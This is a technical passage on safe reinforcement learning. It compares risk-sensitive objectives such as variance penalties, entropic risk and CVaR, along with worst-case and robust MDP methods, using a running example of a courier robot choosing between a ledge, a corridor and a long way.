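| Total at most $d$, almost surely | Every step at most $z_t$, almost surely | Yes, and the reverse | An overspent budget can't recover |
| Expected number of unsafe steps at most $\delta$ | Chance of any unsafe step at most $\delta$ | Yes | Union bound |
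| Chance of any unsafe step at most $\delta$ | Expected number of unsafe steps at most $\delta$ | No | Ten unsafe steps in 1% of runs, with $\delta = 0.05$ |
| Average total at most $\delta k$ | Chance of a total of $k$ or more at most $\delta$ | Yes | Markov's inequality |
| Chance of a total above $d$ at most $\delta$ | Average total at most $d$ | No | The ledge if a fall costs 10,000, with $d = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$ |
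| Average cost of step $t$ at most $w_t$, where the $w_t$ add up to $d$ | Average total at most $d$ | Yes | Add up the limits |
| Average total at most $d$ | Average cost of step $t$ at most $w_t$, where the $w_t$ add up to $d$ | No | With $d = 1$, "1, then 0" needs $w_0 = 1$ and "0, then 1" needs $w_1 = 1$ |

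## Risk-sensitive objectives

An average budget is risk-neutral about cost, and a chance constraint ignores the size of a violation. Most risk-sensitive objectives instead give extra weight to the worst outcomes. They summarise the distribution of a trajectory's total cost $C$ in a single number $\rho(C)$, which the designer can put into the objective or into a constraint:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\rho(C) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi\; J(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; \rho(C) \le d$$

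The same measures work for returns, where the bad outcomes are the low ones.

### Variance and good surprises

The oldest of these measures adds a penalty for variability to the average:

$$\rho(C) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \kappa \operatorname{Var}(C), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[(C - \mathbb{E}[C])^2\big]$$

In 1952, Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by weighing mean against variance (*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, 2025). For the courier, the cost of a ledge trip has a variance of 99, while the corridor always costs 10, so its variance is zero. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the ledge scores 10.9 and the corridor 10, so the corridor now looks slightly safer.

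Designers can also limit the variance itself. García and Fernández describe methods that maximise expected return while keeping its variance below a threshold. A limit on the variance of cost would be a poor safety requirement on its own, because a route that cost 1,000 on every trip would satisfy it.

Variance measures distance from the average in both directions, so a trip that goes unexpectedly well also counts as risk. Suppose somebody pads the corridor wall on one day in ten, at random, and trips on those days cost nothing. The average cost falls from 10 to 9, but the variance rises from 0 to 9. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the score gets worse, from 10 to 10.8. The objective therefore favors the wall that is never padded, even though padding never raises the cost of a trip.

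García and Fernández also point out that variance can miss rare, severe harm. For example, suppose one route costs 0 or 20 with equal probability, and another costs 9 on 100 trips out of 101 and 110 on the remaining one. Both have an average cost of 10 and a variance of 100, so no choice of $\kappa$ can separate them.

When an agent acts over several steps, limiting the variance of its total reward can make it give up reward. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) give an example in which an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the variance of the total must be zero, the agent has to choose 0 after receiving 1 and 1 after receiving 0, so that the total is always 1. Always choosing 1 would produce a total of 1 or 2, which is never worse. They also prove that maximising expected return under a variance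 limit is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. If the limit is on expected cost instead, the problem can be solved with a linear program.

Penalizing better-than-expected outcomes is sometimes appropriate. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a machine that deposits material on components that the manufacturer wants to be alike. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) likewise reports that engineers in manufacturing and process control still prefer mean-variance objectives, because variance corresponds directly to process variability. But it is hard to see why a policy should be penalized for causing fewer accidents than usual.

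### Exponential utility

Exponential utility makes each additional unit of cost worse than the last. The agent averages $e^{\beta C}$ instead of $C$, then converts the result back into units of cost:

$$\rho_\beta(C) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big]$$

The entropic risk of a random cost is the guaranteed cost that the agent would consider equally bad. The parameter $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. Entropic risk approaches the average cost as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the worst possible cost as $\beta$ approaches infinity. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) credit a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson with introducing entropic risk as a criterion for MDPs, and warn that many papers use "risk-sensitive" to mean it alone.

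With $\beta = 0.1$, a fall from the ledge contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, and a trip without one contributes 1. The average is $0.99 + 0.01 \times 22{,}026 \approx 221$, and the ledge's entropic risk is ten times the logarithm of that, or about 54. The corridor's cost is certain, so its entropic risk is 10 for any $\beta$, much better than the ledge's. With $\beta = 0.01$, the ledge's entropic risk is only 1.7, which makes it much better than the corridor. The ranking changes at a $\beta$ of about 0.039.

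This matters more because designers lack a good way to choose $\beta$, whose effect depends on the units of cost. If the owner starts recording costs in units a tenth as large, every recorded cost becomes ten times as big. This has the same effect on the ranking as raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, so the robot would switch routes even though the actual costs hadn't changed.

For small $\beta$, entropic risk is close to the average plus a variance penalty:

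$$\rho_\beta(C) \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}(C)$$

The exponential objective depends on the whole cost distribution, including rare, large costs. García and Fernández conclude that exponential methods identify risk with variance and therefore share its weaknesses, but this seems too strong. At $\beta = 0.1$, the variance-based approximation gives the ledge a risk of about 6, while the exact value is 54. The exponential objective also never gives the unpadded wall a lower risk than the padded one, because lowering the cost of some trips can't increase the average of $e^{\beta C}$.

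The constraint $\rho_\beta(C) \le d$ implies that the average cost is at most $d$, because entropic risk is never below the average. How much stricter it is than a limit on the average depends heavily on $\beta$. With $d = 5$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the constraint allows a courier that mixes the ledge with the long way to fall on up to 3% of trips, so it can take the ledge every time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the courier is allowed to fall on only about one trip in 34,000.

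The exponential also makes learning harder. At $\beta = 0.1$, falls contribute 220 of the ledge's average of 221 but happen on only one trip in 100, so estimates from a few trips vary widely. In 2015, García and Fernández judged the criterion poorly suited to methods that learn without a model of the environment. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) also notes that estimates of the policy's gradient can have high variance. Its algorithm, which adds stabilising mechanisms, learned risk-averse policies with high returns on complex simulated tasks.

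### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Its definition builds on a simpler quantity, the value at risk $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, which is the smallest cost that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of trips do not exceed. Requiring $\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ is the same as requiring that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of trips cost more than $d$, so it is a chance constraint under another name. CVaR averages over everything beyond that point:

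$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u(C)\, du$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the courier's owner looks at the worst 100 trips in every 1,000. On the ledge, these are ten falls and 90 trips without a fall, so their average cost is $10 \times 100 / 100 = 10$. In the corridor, every trip costs 10, so the worst 10% also average 10. An owner who ranks routes by this average has no reason to prefer either one.

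Many papers define CVaR as the average cost of trips that cost at least the value at risk. This definition is correct for smooth distributions, which *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) assumes for simplicity, but not for the ledge. The ledge's $\text{VaR}_{0.1}$ is 0 and every trip costs at least 0, so the definition gives the average over all trips, which is 1. Averaging only the trips that cost more than 0 gives 100. The correct value is 10, because the worst 10% of trips includes some that cost nothing.

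Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a formula that makes CVaR easier to optimise:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

An algorithm can search for $\eta$ and the policy together, without first computing the value at risk. In the ledge example, the minimum is at $\eta = 0$ and equals $1/0.1 = 10$.

The measures rank the ledge and the corridor differently:

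| Measure of cost | Long way | Corridor | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Average plus 0.1 times the variance | 0 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0 | 10 | 54 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 10 | 20 |

An agent can also maximise the CVaR of its return. When harm is part of the reward, a ledge trip earns 10 without a fall and −90 with one. The worst 10% of trips earn an average of 0 on the ledge, 6 on the long way and −2 in the corridor. An agent that maximises this tail average takes the long way, whereas one that maximises expected return takes the ledge.

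CVaR has several properties that economists want from a risk measure and that define a "coherent" one. If one policy never costs less than another, its risk is at least as high. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds that amount to the risk, and doubling every cost doubles it, so a change of units doesn't alter any ranking. Combining two risks never produces more than their sum. Variance fails the padded-wall test, and entropic risk depends on units. Value at risk breaks the rule about combining risks. If each of two independent robots has a 4% chance of falling, each has a $\text{VaR}_{0.05}$ of 0. The chance that at least one falls is 7.8%, so their combined $\text{VaR}_{0.05}$ is 100. (Every coherent measure also equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability models.)

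### What a CVaR limit guarantees

A limit of $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ implies both an average budget and a chance constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(C > d) \le \alpha$$

The average cost over all trips can't exceed the average over the worst ones, which proves the first inequality. For the second, suppose that more than a fraction $\alpha$ of trips have a cost above $d$. The worst fraction $\alpha$ would then consist entirely of such trips, so its average would exceed $d$, violating the limit.

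However, neither inequality implies the CVaR limit. The ledge has an average cost of 1, and only 1% of its trips cost more than 5, but its worst 10% of trips cost 10 on average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses CVaR as a constraint for this reason. It shows that, ignoring estimation error, an average cost of at most $d$ guarantees only that CVaR is at most $d/\alpha$. With $d = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound is 10, which is the ledge's CVaR.

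This equality also shows a weakness of CVaR, which is that it can leave the agent risk-neutral when harm is rare. When fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of trips incur any cost, the worst fraction $\alpha$ contains all of the harm, so CVaR is the average cost divided by $\alpha$. If the robot may use only the ledge and the long way, a CVaR limit of 5 with $\alpha = 0.1$ is therefore the same as an average budget of 0.5, and the robot can again toss a coin at the depot and fall once in 200 trips. The ledge's CVaR also stays at 10 if falls become ten times as costly and a tenth as likely. To make the agent averse to harm this rare, the designer has to choose a smaller $\alpha$, and CVaR then takes more data to estimate.

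CVaR is also very sensitive to extreme values. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small change in probabilities can raise CVaR by any amount. Suppose one ledge trip in 10,000 has a recorded cost of a million. This adds about 1,000 to the ledge's CVaR and leaves its $\text{VaR}_{0.1}$ at zero. The owner should want the measure to react if the cost is real, but a false reading from a faulty sensor would raise CVaR by the same amount.

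### Plans that look wrong halfway through

A policy is time-consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Policies that maximise expected return are time-consistent, but a policy chosen to optimise CVaR at the start may not be, so an agent that replans partway through may abandon it.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) constructs a small example with $\alpha = 0.1$. An agent earns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a second decision. There it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

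| Choice at the second decision | Average of the worst 10%, seen from the start | Average of the worst 10%, seen on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |

At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those in which the agent reaches the second decision, so it evaluates the gamble by its average of 0.7 and plans to take it. Once it reaches that decision, it applies the same rule to only the worst 10% of what can still happen, which is the loss of 2. It then rejects the gamble, even though it has learned nothing unexpected.

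One way to keep the agent to its original plan is to change the tail level as it goes. In this example, $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches the second decision. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) adds the current tail level to the state so that an algorithm can plan this way. However, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a task in which no single policy based on state and current level is optimal for agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because all three reach the same state with a level of 0.5 but each needs a different action there.

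Another solution is nested CVaR, which works backwards from the end and applies CVaR at every step to the risk already calculated for the next step. This is time-consistent but can be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that, after the second decision, a loss of 5 has a probability of only 0.001. The agent reaches this loss through a series of branches that each have a probability of 0.1. At every branch, the worst 10% of outcomes contains only the bad branch, so the risk calculated at the start is the full 5, and the agent prefers a certain loss of 4.

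Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent on a grid above a lava pit. The reward was 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling in, and the agent sometimes slipped downwards. With $\alpha = 0.18$, the nested version went straight to the left exit. An agent that applied the same CVaR anew in every state headed for the right exit but turned back after slipping. The version committed to its original plan kept going even in the row just above the lava, although an agent that started there with the same $\alpha$ would have turned back. This behaviour is consistent with the original plan, but an owner may not want a robot that accepts more risk because its trip is already going badly.

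Designers can't avoid these trade-offs by choosing a different risk measure. Shapiro and Li cite a result that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the average and the worst case can be decomposed into a chain of measures of the same kind. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) drops the coherence requirement and proves that, under mild conditions, a time-consistent measure that depends only on the distribution of the final outcome must be entropic. A designer who wants a measure between the average and the worst case must therefore accept entropic risk and its dependence on units, give up time consistency, or use a nested measure that also depends on when the agent learns what will happen.

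*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) shows that even entropic risk loses its time consistency when later costs are discounted. Suppose the long way is closed, $\beta = 0.1$ and the discount factor is 0.99. About 230 steps before the courier has to choose a route, discounting shrinks the costs of each route to a tenth, which is equivalent to using $\beta = 0.01$. The courier therefore plans to take the ledge, but when it arrives, the costs count in full and it takes the corridor instead.

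### Tail costs of trained policies

Benchmarks usually report only average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, also measured cost in the worst episodes for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym. They ran every trained policy for 100 test episodes and averaged the costs of the ten most costly. A policy counts as tail-safe if this average is within the cost budget of 25.

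| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Return | Average cost | Worst-10% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with multiplier | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC with multiplier | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO with multiplier | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| TRPO with multiplier | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
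| SAC with multiplier | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO with multiplier | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

None of the nine results was tail-safe, with costs in the worst 10% of episodes between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO kept its average cost within the budget. In the other eight results, the algorithm failed to meet even the constraint it was trained on, so only CPO's result fits the paper's title. CPO's worst 10% of episodes accounted for about 73% of its total cost, and it earned little reward.

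Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints on PointGoal1:

- a learned estimate of whether a violation is avoidable, which tells the agent when to stop pursuing reward;
- the remaining budget as part of the state, as in Sauté RL;
- a multiplier that responds to the worst recent episodes;
- a learned distribution of future cost, from which the agent penalises the upper tail.

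All four families failed in the same way. As the penalties increased, return fell towards zero while the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130. Further runs of the last two families on PointButton1 also failed. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would make it hard to penalise danger without also penalising the task. That could explain the lost reward but not the high cost. A robot that stood still on PointGoal1 would presumably hit very little, so the limit is probably achievable and training failed to find a policy that meets it. The evidence comes from 38 training runs, one for each configuration. Only 17 policies on PointGoal1, including one trained without a constraint, have comparable test results.

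Results were much better on tasks with simulated walking and running robots, where each step above a speed limit had a cost of 1. Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, combines a CVaR penalty with exploration that favours promising actions. It was tail-safe in every run on three of four such tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. The CVaR penalty may not be the reason, however. A version that penalised average cost instead was also tail-safe in every run on the two tasks where they tested it. SAC with a multiplier also became tail-safe on those two tasks when they trained it with a lower average budget, although they ran each setting only once.

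The paper attributes the difference to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC earned high returns while staying within budget in all test episodes on one running task and in 99.5% on a walking task. On PointButton1, only 7% of test episodes were both safe and high-return. Part of this explanation follows from the definition of CVaR, since a policy can be tail-safe only if more than 90% of its episodes are within budget. Meeting that condition does not guarantee tail safety, however. In one run with two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst 10% still had an average cost of 116.

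A robot's control over its own speed may matter more than any of this, because the navigation layouts change in every episode and the speed limits don't. The experiments can't settle this, since at least one method was tail-safe on every speed task and none was on any navigation task. Tetteh and Fleming looked for a transition between these outcomes by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1. The worst-10% cost was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. They trained only one policy for each number of hazards, and even the policy with one hazard exceeded the cost limit.

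## Worst-case robustness

The risk-sensitive objectives above take the probabilities as given. Worst-case methods ignore the probabilities or allow for errors in them, and plan for the worst case. This can mean the unluckiest outcome under known probabilities, the least favourable probabilities, or an opponent's most harmful behaviour.

### The unluckiest outcome

In 1994, Heger proposed judging a policy by the lowest return it can produce. If $\Omega^\pi$ contains every trajectory that is possible under policy $\pi$, the objective is

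$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\tau \in \Omega^\pi} G(\tau)$$

García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example of a small MDP with two policies, $\pi$ and $\mu$:

| Policy | Average return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | $311 + 2\gamma$ | $44 + 2\gamma$ |
| $\mu$ | $310 + 2\gamma$ | $310 + 2\gamma$ |

An agent that maximises expected return chooses $\pi$ because its average return is 1 higher than that of $\mu$. An agent using Heger's criterion instead chooses $\mu$, since its lowest return is 266 higher. The average and minimum returns of $\mu$ are equal, so it earns the same return every time.

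When the courier robot's reward includes harm, its lowest possible returns are 6 on the long way, −2 in the corridor and −90 on the ledge. Under the worst-case criterion, the robot therefore takes the long way, and it would do so even if the probability of a fall were one in a billion. García and Fernández call this criterion too restrictive in general because it gives full weight to severe events that may never occur.

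Ignoring probabilities can also make an agent reckless. Suppose the robot could fall on any route, but the probability is only one in a million on the long way and in the corridor. The lowest returns are then −94 on the long way, −102 in the corridor and still −90 on the ledge. The robot therefore takes the ledge, where it is 10,000 times as likely to fall, because the return after a fall is highest there.

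Heger also gave a learning rule for this criterion. It modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the average return from taking each action in each state. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the new rule is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

The estimates have to start high, because they can only go down. A courier that has tried all three routes without falling has an estimate of 10 for the ledge, so it keeps taking the ledge until its first fall. The estimate then drops to −90 and stays there, however many good trips follow.

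In 2003, Gaskett tested the rule in a simulated world with a cliff and random movements. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate, and it became so pessimistic that the rule could do more harm than good. Gaskett then tried a compromise, which moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\Big((1-\beta) \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent was still about as pessimistic as the $\hat{Q}$ agent but, unlike it, sometimes reached the goal. The minimum in this formula is over the agent's own next actions, not over chance outcomes. A state beside the cliff therefore gets a low value because the agent could step off, even if it never would.

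Heger also proposed a milder version that ignores the lowest returns as long as their combined probability is less than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it ignores falls from the ledge, as value at risk does.

### The least favourable model

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who both published in 2005, though Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it back to 1973. The objective is

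$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The agent guards against model uncertainty, but it is still risk-neutral within each model because it scores policies by expected return. If the owner knows that the probability of a fall is exactly 0.01, the uncertainty set contains one model and the problem is an ordinary MDP.

Suppose the owner knows only that the probability is between 0.005 and 0.08. The ledge's expected cost is between 0.5 and 8, so the worst case exceeds the budget of 5. If harm is part of the reward, the ledge is worth $10 - 8 = 2$ in the worst model, so the robot takes the long way, which is worth 6.

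### Rectangular sets

Planning for the worst model is hard in general. Grand-Clément shows that even working out the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Most work therefore assumes that the set is rectangular, which means that the transition probabilities in one state put no restriction on those in another. An $s$-rectangular set has this property for states, and an $sa$-rectangular set has it for every combination of state and action. For an $sa$-rectangular set, the best worst-case return $v(s)$ from each state satisfies

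$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \Big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the possible distributions of the next state. This is the usual dynamic programming equation with an extra minimum. An algorithm can find the worst probabilities for each action separately, then combine them into a single model that is worst everywhere at once. If the set isn't rectangular, the combined model may not belong to it.

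Independence can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a delivery crosses two ledges on opposite sides of a building. The wind comes from one side or the other, and the robot falls with probability 0.04 on the exposed ledge and never on the sheltered one. The expected cost is 4 in either wind. A rectangular set that contains both possibilities also contains a model in which both ledges are exposed, where the expected cost is nearly 8. This exceeds the budget, so the robot has to avoid the route even though it is within budget in any real wind.

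This problem is hard to avoid. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proves that, without extra assumptions, rectangular sets are the only ones that work with dynamic programming. Computation can still be hard with rectangular sets. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for some ways of measuring the distance between models and hardness results for others.

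The choice of the set of models also determines whether learning helps. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, while a policy with memory is right from the second attempt onwards. If the set also includes a model in which both actions lead to a reward half the time, memory no longer improves the worst case, because past outcomes don't help the agent choose in that model.

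### How the size of the set controls caution

In practice, designers usually start with an estimated model $\hat{P}$ and include every model within a certain distance of it:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \{\, p : D\big(p,\, \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The radius $\epsilon$ controls how cautious the agent is. For the courier, only the highest fall probability in the set matters. The table shows how often the courier may take the ledge, taking the long way on its other trips, if its expected cost must be at most 5 under every model.

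| Highest fall probability | Ledge's worst expected cost | Largest share of trips on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.08 | 8 | 62.5% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 25% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% |

In the last row, the set includes a model in which the robot falls every time it takes the ledge, so the worst expected cost of a ledge trip equals the cost of its worst outcome. The robot is still allowed to take the ledge on one trip in 20, because the model doesn't affect how often the robot randomly chooses it. A limit on the worst outcome would rule out the ledge entirely.

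The owner can base the radius on data. Grand-Clément shows that if the set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\zeta$, the chosen policy achieves at least its worst-case return over the set with at least that probability. For example, after 36 walks along the ledge without a fall, the owner can be 95% confident that the fall probability is below 0.08. The 59-trip test described earlier would lower that limit to below 0.05, and the robot could then take the ledge every time.

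### Disturbances from an adversary

An agent may also have to cope with an opponent, or with disturbances that the designer treats as one. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, use the example of a car merging into a busy lane. If it merges aggressively, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, others may speed up. They give the adversary its own policy $\bar\pi$, which chooses an action $\bar{a}_t$ in each state:

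$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\bar\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\bar\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \bar{a}_t) + \omega_t$$

Here $\omega_t$ is random noise. The same form covers an adversary that interferes with the agent's actions, for instance by pushing a robot as it takes a step.

If the adversary instead tampers with the agent's sensors, the agent sees $\nu(s_t)$ when the true state is $s_t$:

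$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)$$

The set $B(s)$ contains the readings that the adversary can produce in state $s$. If the adversary can shift the courier robot's measured distance from the edge by up to 10 cm, the robot could already be at the edge when the reading is 10 cm.

Ganguly and colleagues' claim that a fixed uncertainty set can't represent drivers who react to the car seems too strong. In their formula, the adversary chooses its action separately in each state, so if $f$ is known, the adversary's possible policies produce an $s$-rectangular set of transition models. Their objection is more convincing against a set containing only models close to a simulator. Tampering with sensors is harder to represent as a fixed set, because the effect of a false reading depends on the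 agent's policy.

The algorithm learns $f$ from experience, and its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. But the regret bound contains a constant $C$ raised to the power of the episode length. With $C = 2$ and episodes of 20 steps, that factor alone is more than a million.

For neural networks, designers often train the agent and an adversary in turn, each against the current version of the other. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez warn that the two must be well matched in ability. A trained adversary also finds only some harmful disturbances, so an agent that withstands it may still fail against a stronger adversary. *ACReL* (2021) gives the adversary a disturbance budget for the whole trajectory, because a sensible limit for each step is hard to choose.

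### Robust return and robust constraints

A robust MDP maximizes the worst-case return, which improves safety only if harm lowers the return. When cost is separate from reward, the courier earns 10 for a ledge trip even if it falls, so it always takes the ledge, however large the uncertainty set.

To protect against harm as well, the designer needs a robust constrained MDP, which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, define with a worst case in both places. In terms of reward and cost:

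$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J^P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_c^P(\pi) \le d$$

The superscript $P$ denotes the model the agent uses to compute the expected return or cost. With a budget of 5 and fall probabilities up to 0.08, the courier under the best policy takes the ledge on 62.5% of trips and earns 8.5 on average.

The worst model for the return may differ from the worst model for the cost. A headwind could delay deliveries and lower the return, while a tailwind could push the robot off the ledge. Multiplier methods rely on combining reward and cost into a single reward, but when each has its own worst model, the result isn't a single robust MDP. The linear program also fails, because the same policy produces different visitation frequencies under different models. Ma and colleagues construct an example with two states and one uncertain probability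 in which strong duality fails, so the best value from the multiplier method differs from the true optimum.

Efforts to find a reliable alternative have gone badly. In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) presented what they called the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy. The paper now opens with an erratum stating that its main result is incorrect. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, explain the error using a three-state task with two possible models. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and always choosing the other has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Yet any small change to the worse policy increases its worst-case cost, so a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at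 the worse one.

They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even with an $sa$-rectangular set. Merely deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard too. (With a single constraint this second question is easier, since the agent only has to minimise one worst-case cost, which is an ordinary robust MDP.)

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) claimed a guarantee of this kind in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*. Their algorithm reduces the largest violation while any constraint is violated and otherwise improves the objective. They state that it finds a policy that meets every constraint and is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 result, which covers cases where each iteration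 would be easy to compute. The algorithm may still be useful in practice, since on four small tasks it ran about two to six times as fast as the 2024 method and found policies that met the constraints. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, which included a grid world, their robust algorithm also met the worst-case constraint, while a non-robust version could violate it.

Limits on individual steps can also be made robust. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a robust problem of this kind with an easier one whose solution has the same worst-case reward and exceeds the cost limit by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. But if a per-step limit must hold for every possible outcome, uncertainty about probabilities matters only if it changes which outcomes are possible.

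### CVaR as a limited worst case

Conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, also has an interpretation in terms of wrong models. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* proves that, for a fixed policy, it equals the worst expected cost over a limited set of altered models:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\hat{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{P}(\tau) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(\tau) \;\text{ for every trajectory } \tau$$

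An imaginary adversary may change the transition probabilities at each step, but it can't make any trajectory more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it was under the original probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it can raise the ledge's fall probability from 0.01 to 0.1. This makes the expected cost 10, which is the ledge's CVaR.

With $\alpha = 0.125$, the adversary can raise the fall probability to 0.08, and the CVaR is 8. An owner who is sure that the probability is 0.01 but averages the cost over only the worst eighth of trips gets the same number as a risk-neutral owner who allows for probabilities up to 0.08. CVaR approaches the ordinary average as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where the adversary can't change the probabilities at all, and the worst possible cost as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

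The limit applies to the whole trajectory, so the adversary can't increase probabilities by the full factor at every step. Suppose the robot falls only if it slips at two successive points, each with probability 0.1. A fall still has a probability of 0.01, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary can raise it to 0.1, for an expected cost of 10. If the adversary could multiply the probabilities by ten at each step separately, both slips would be certain and the expected cost would be 100. Nested CVaR is extremely conservative because it allows these separate increases. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* notes that risk measures applied afresh at every step correspond to rectangular sets, in which the adversary's choice at one step doesn't limit its choices at others.

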